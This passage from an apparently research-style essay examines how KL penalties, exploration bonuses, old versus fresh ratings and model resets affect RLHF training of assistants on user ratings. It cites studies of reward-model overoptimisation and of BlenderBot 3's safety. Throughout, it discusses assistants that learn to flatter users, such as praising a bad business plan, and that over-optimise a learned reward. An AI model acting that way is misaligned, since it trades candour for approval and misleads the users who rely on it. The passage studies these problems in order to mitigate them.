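Suppose the earlier model criticises a bad business plan in 1% of its answers, and criticism gets 2 units more reward than praise. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the assistant learns to criticise the plan in 7% of its answers, and 13% of answer pairs contain one that criticises and one that praises. With a strength of 4, the figures are 1.6% and 3%. The stronger penalty keeps criticism rare despite its higher reward, so the developer gets few comparisons to learn from.

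Rewarding exploration may not fix this. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing exploration bonuses can fail to direct a model towards rarely tried answers when there is a KL penalty, and proposes a different bonus. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses old comparisons, new comparisons and a KL penalty together, and finds that explicit exploration is needed when the old comparisons are not diverse.

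A weak anchor, such as a small KL penalty, can instead preserve variety. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a KL penalty, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of variety, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. Another run started with a small penalty, reduced it after 40 steps and removed it after 80. The model kept exploring for longer, and its accuracy continued to improve past the point where the first run had levelled off.

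*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for both results. A KL penalty preserves variety if the original model is already capable, but it can prevent learning if the original model gives a correct step a low probability. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with a KL term could still solve more of the problems they originally solved than models trained with two common methods. These studies concern tasks with checkable answers, but they suggest that training an assistant on ratings should start from a model that already gives candid answers reasonably often, and then use a mild KL penalty.

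In the formula, this conflict does fairly little harm. If reference data cancelled the entire benefit of exploration, the premium for the three techniques combined would rise from 0.22 to 0.32.

### Tests over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested combinations of fresh ratings, old ratings and resets over four rounds. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human raters, choosing between the answers in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from those choices and then trained the language model.

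The most reliable combination kept the comparisons from every round and restarted the language model from its original version each time. When training used a fixed-size sample of old and new comparisons, models that restarted improved in every round. Those that continued from the previous round became over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average score from the simulated raters stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. However, restarting limited what longer training could achieve, and even the best combination left some over-optimization after four rounds.

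The simulated raters never changed, so an old comparison was as valid as a new one. With a deployed assistant, the developer would have to choose between old ratings, which have wider coverage, and ratings from new people, which are more independent. The developer could reduce this conflict by keeping only the old ratings that came from people's first few conversations.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that combined user ratings with safety data on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. A version trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from a reward model was no safer than the original, even though safety was part of the reward. Versions with additional safety training were much safer and still scored well on the reward model. These results are more encouraging than those of Williams and colleagues, but the experiment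 measured unsafe language after training and did not follow an assistant that kept learning to win its users' approval.

None of these experiments measures how the techniques combine when real users' tastes change in response to the assistant. A developer could test this over several releases by comparing four groups of users who get the first technique, the second, both, or neither. Ratings from new users in each group would show whether the techniques' effects overlap as much as the formula predicts.
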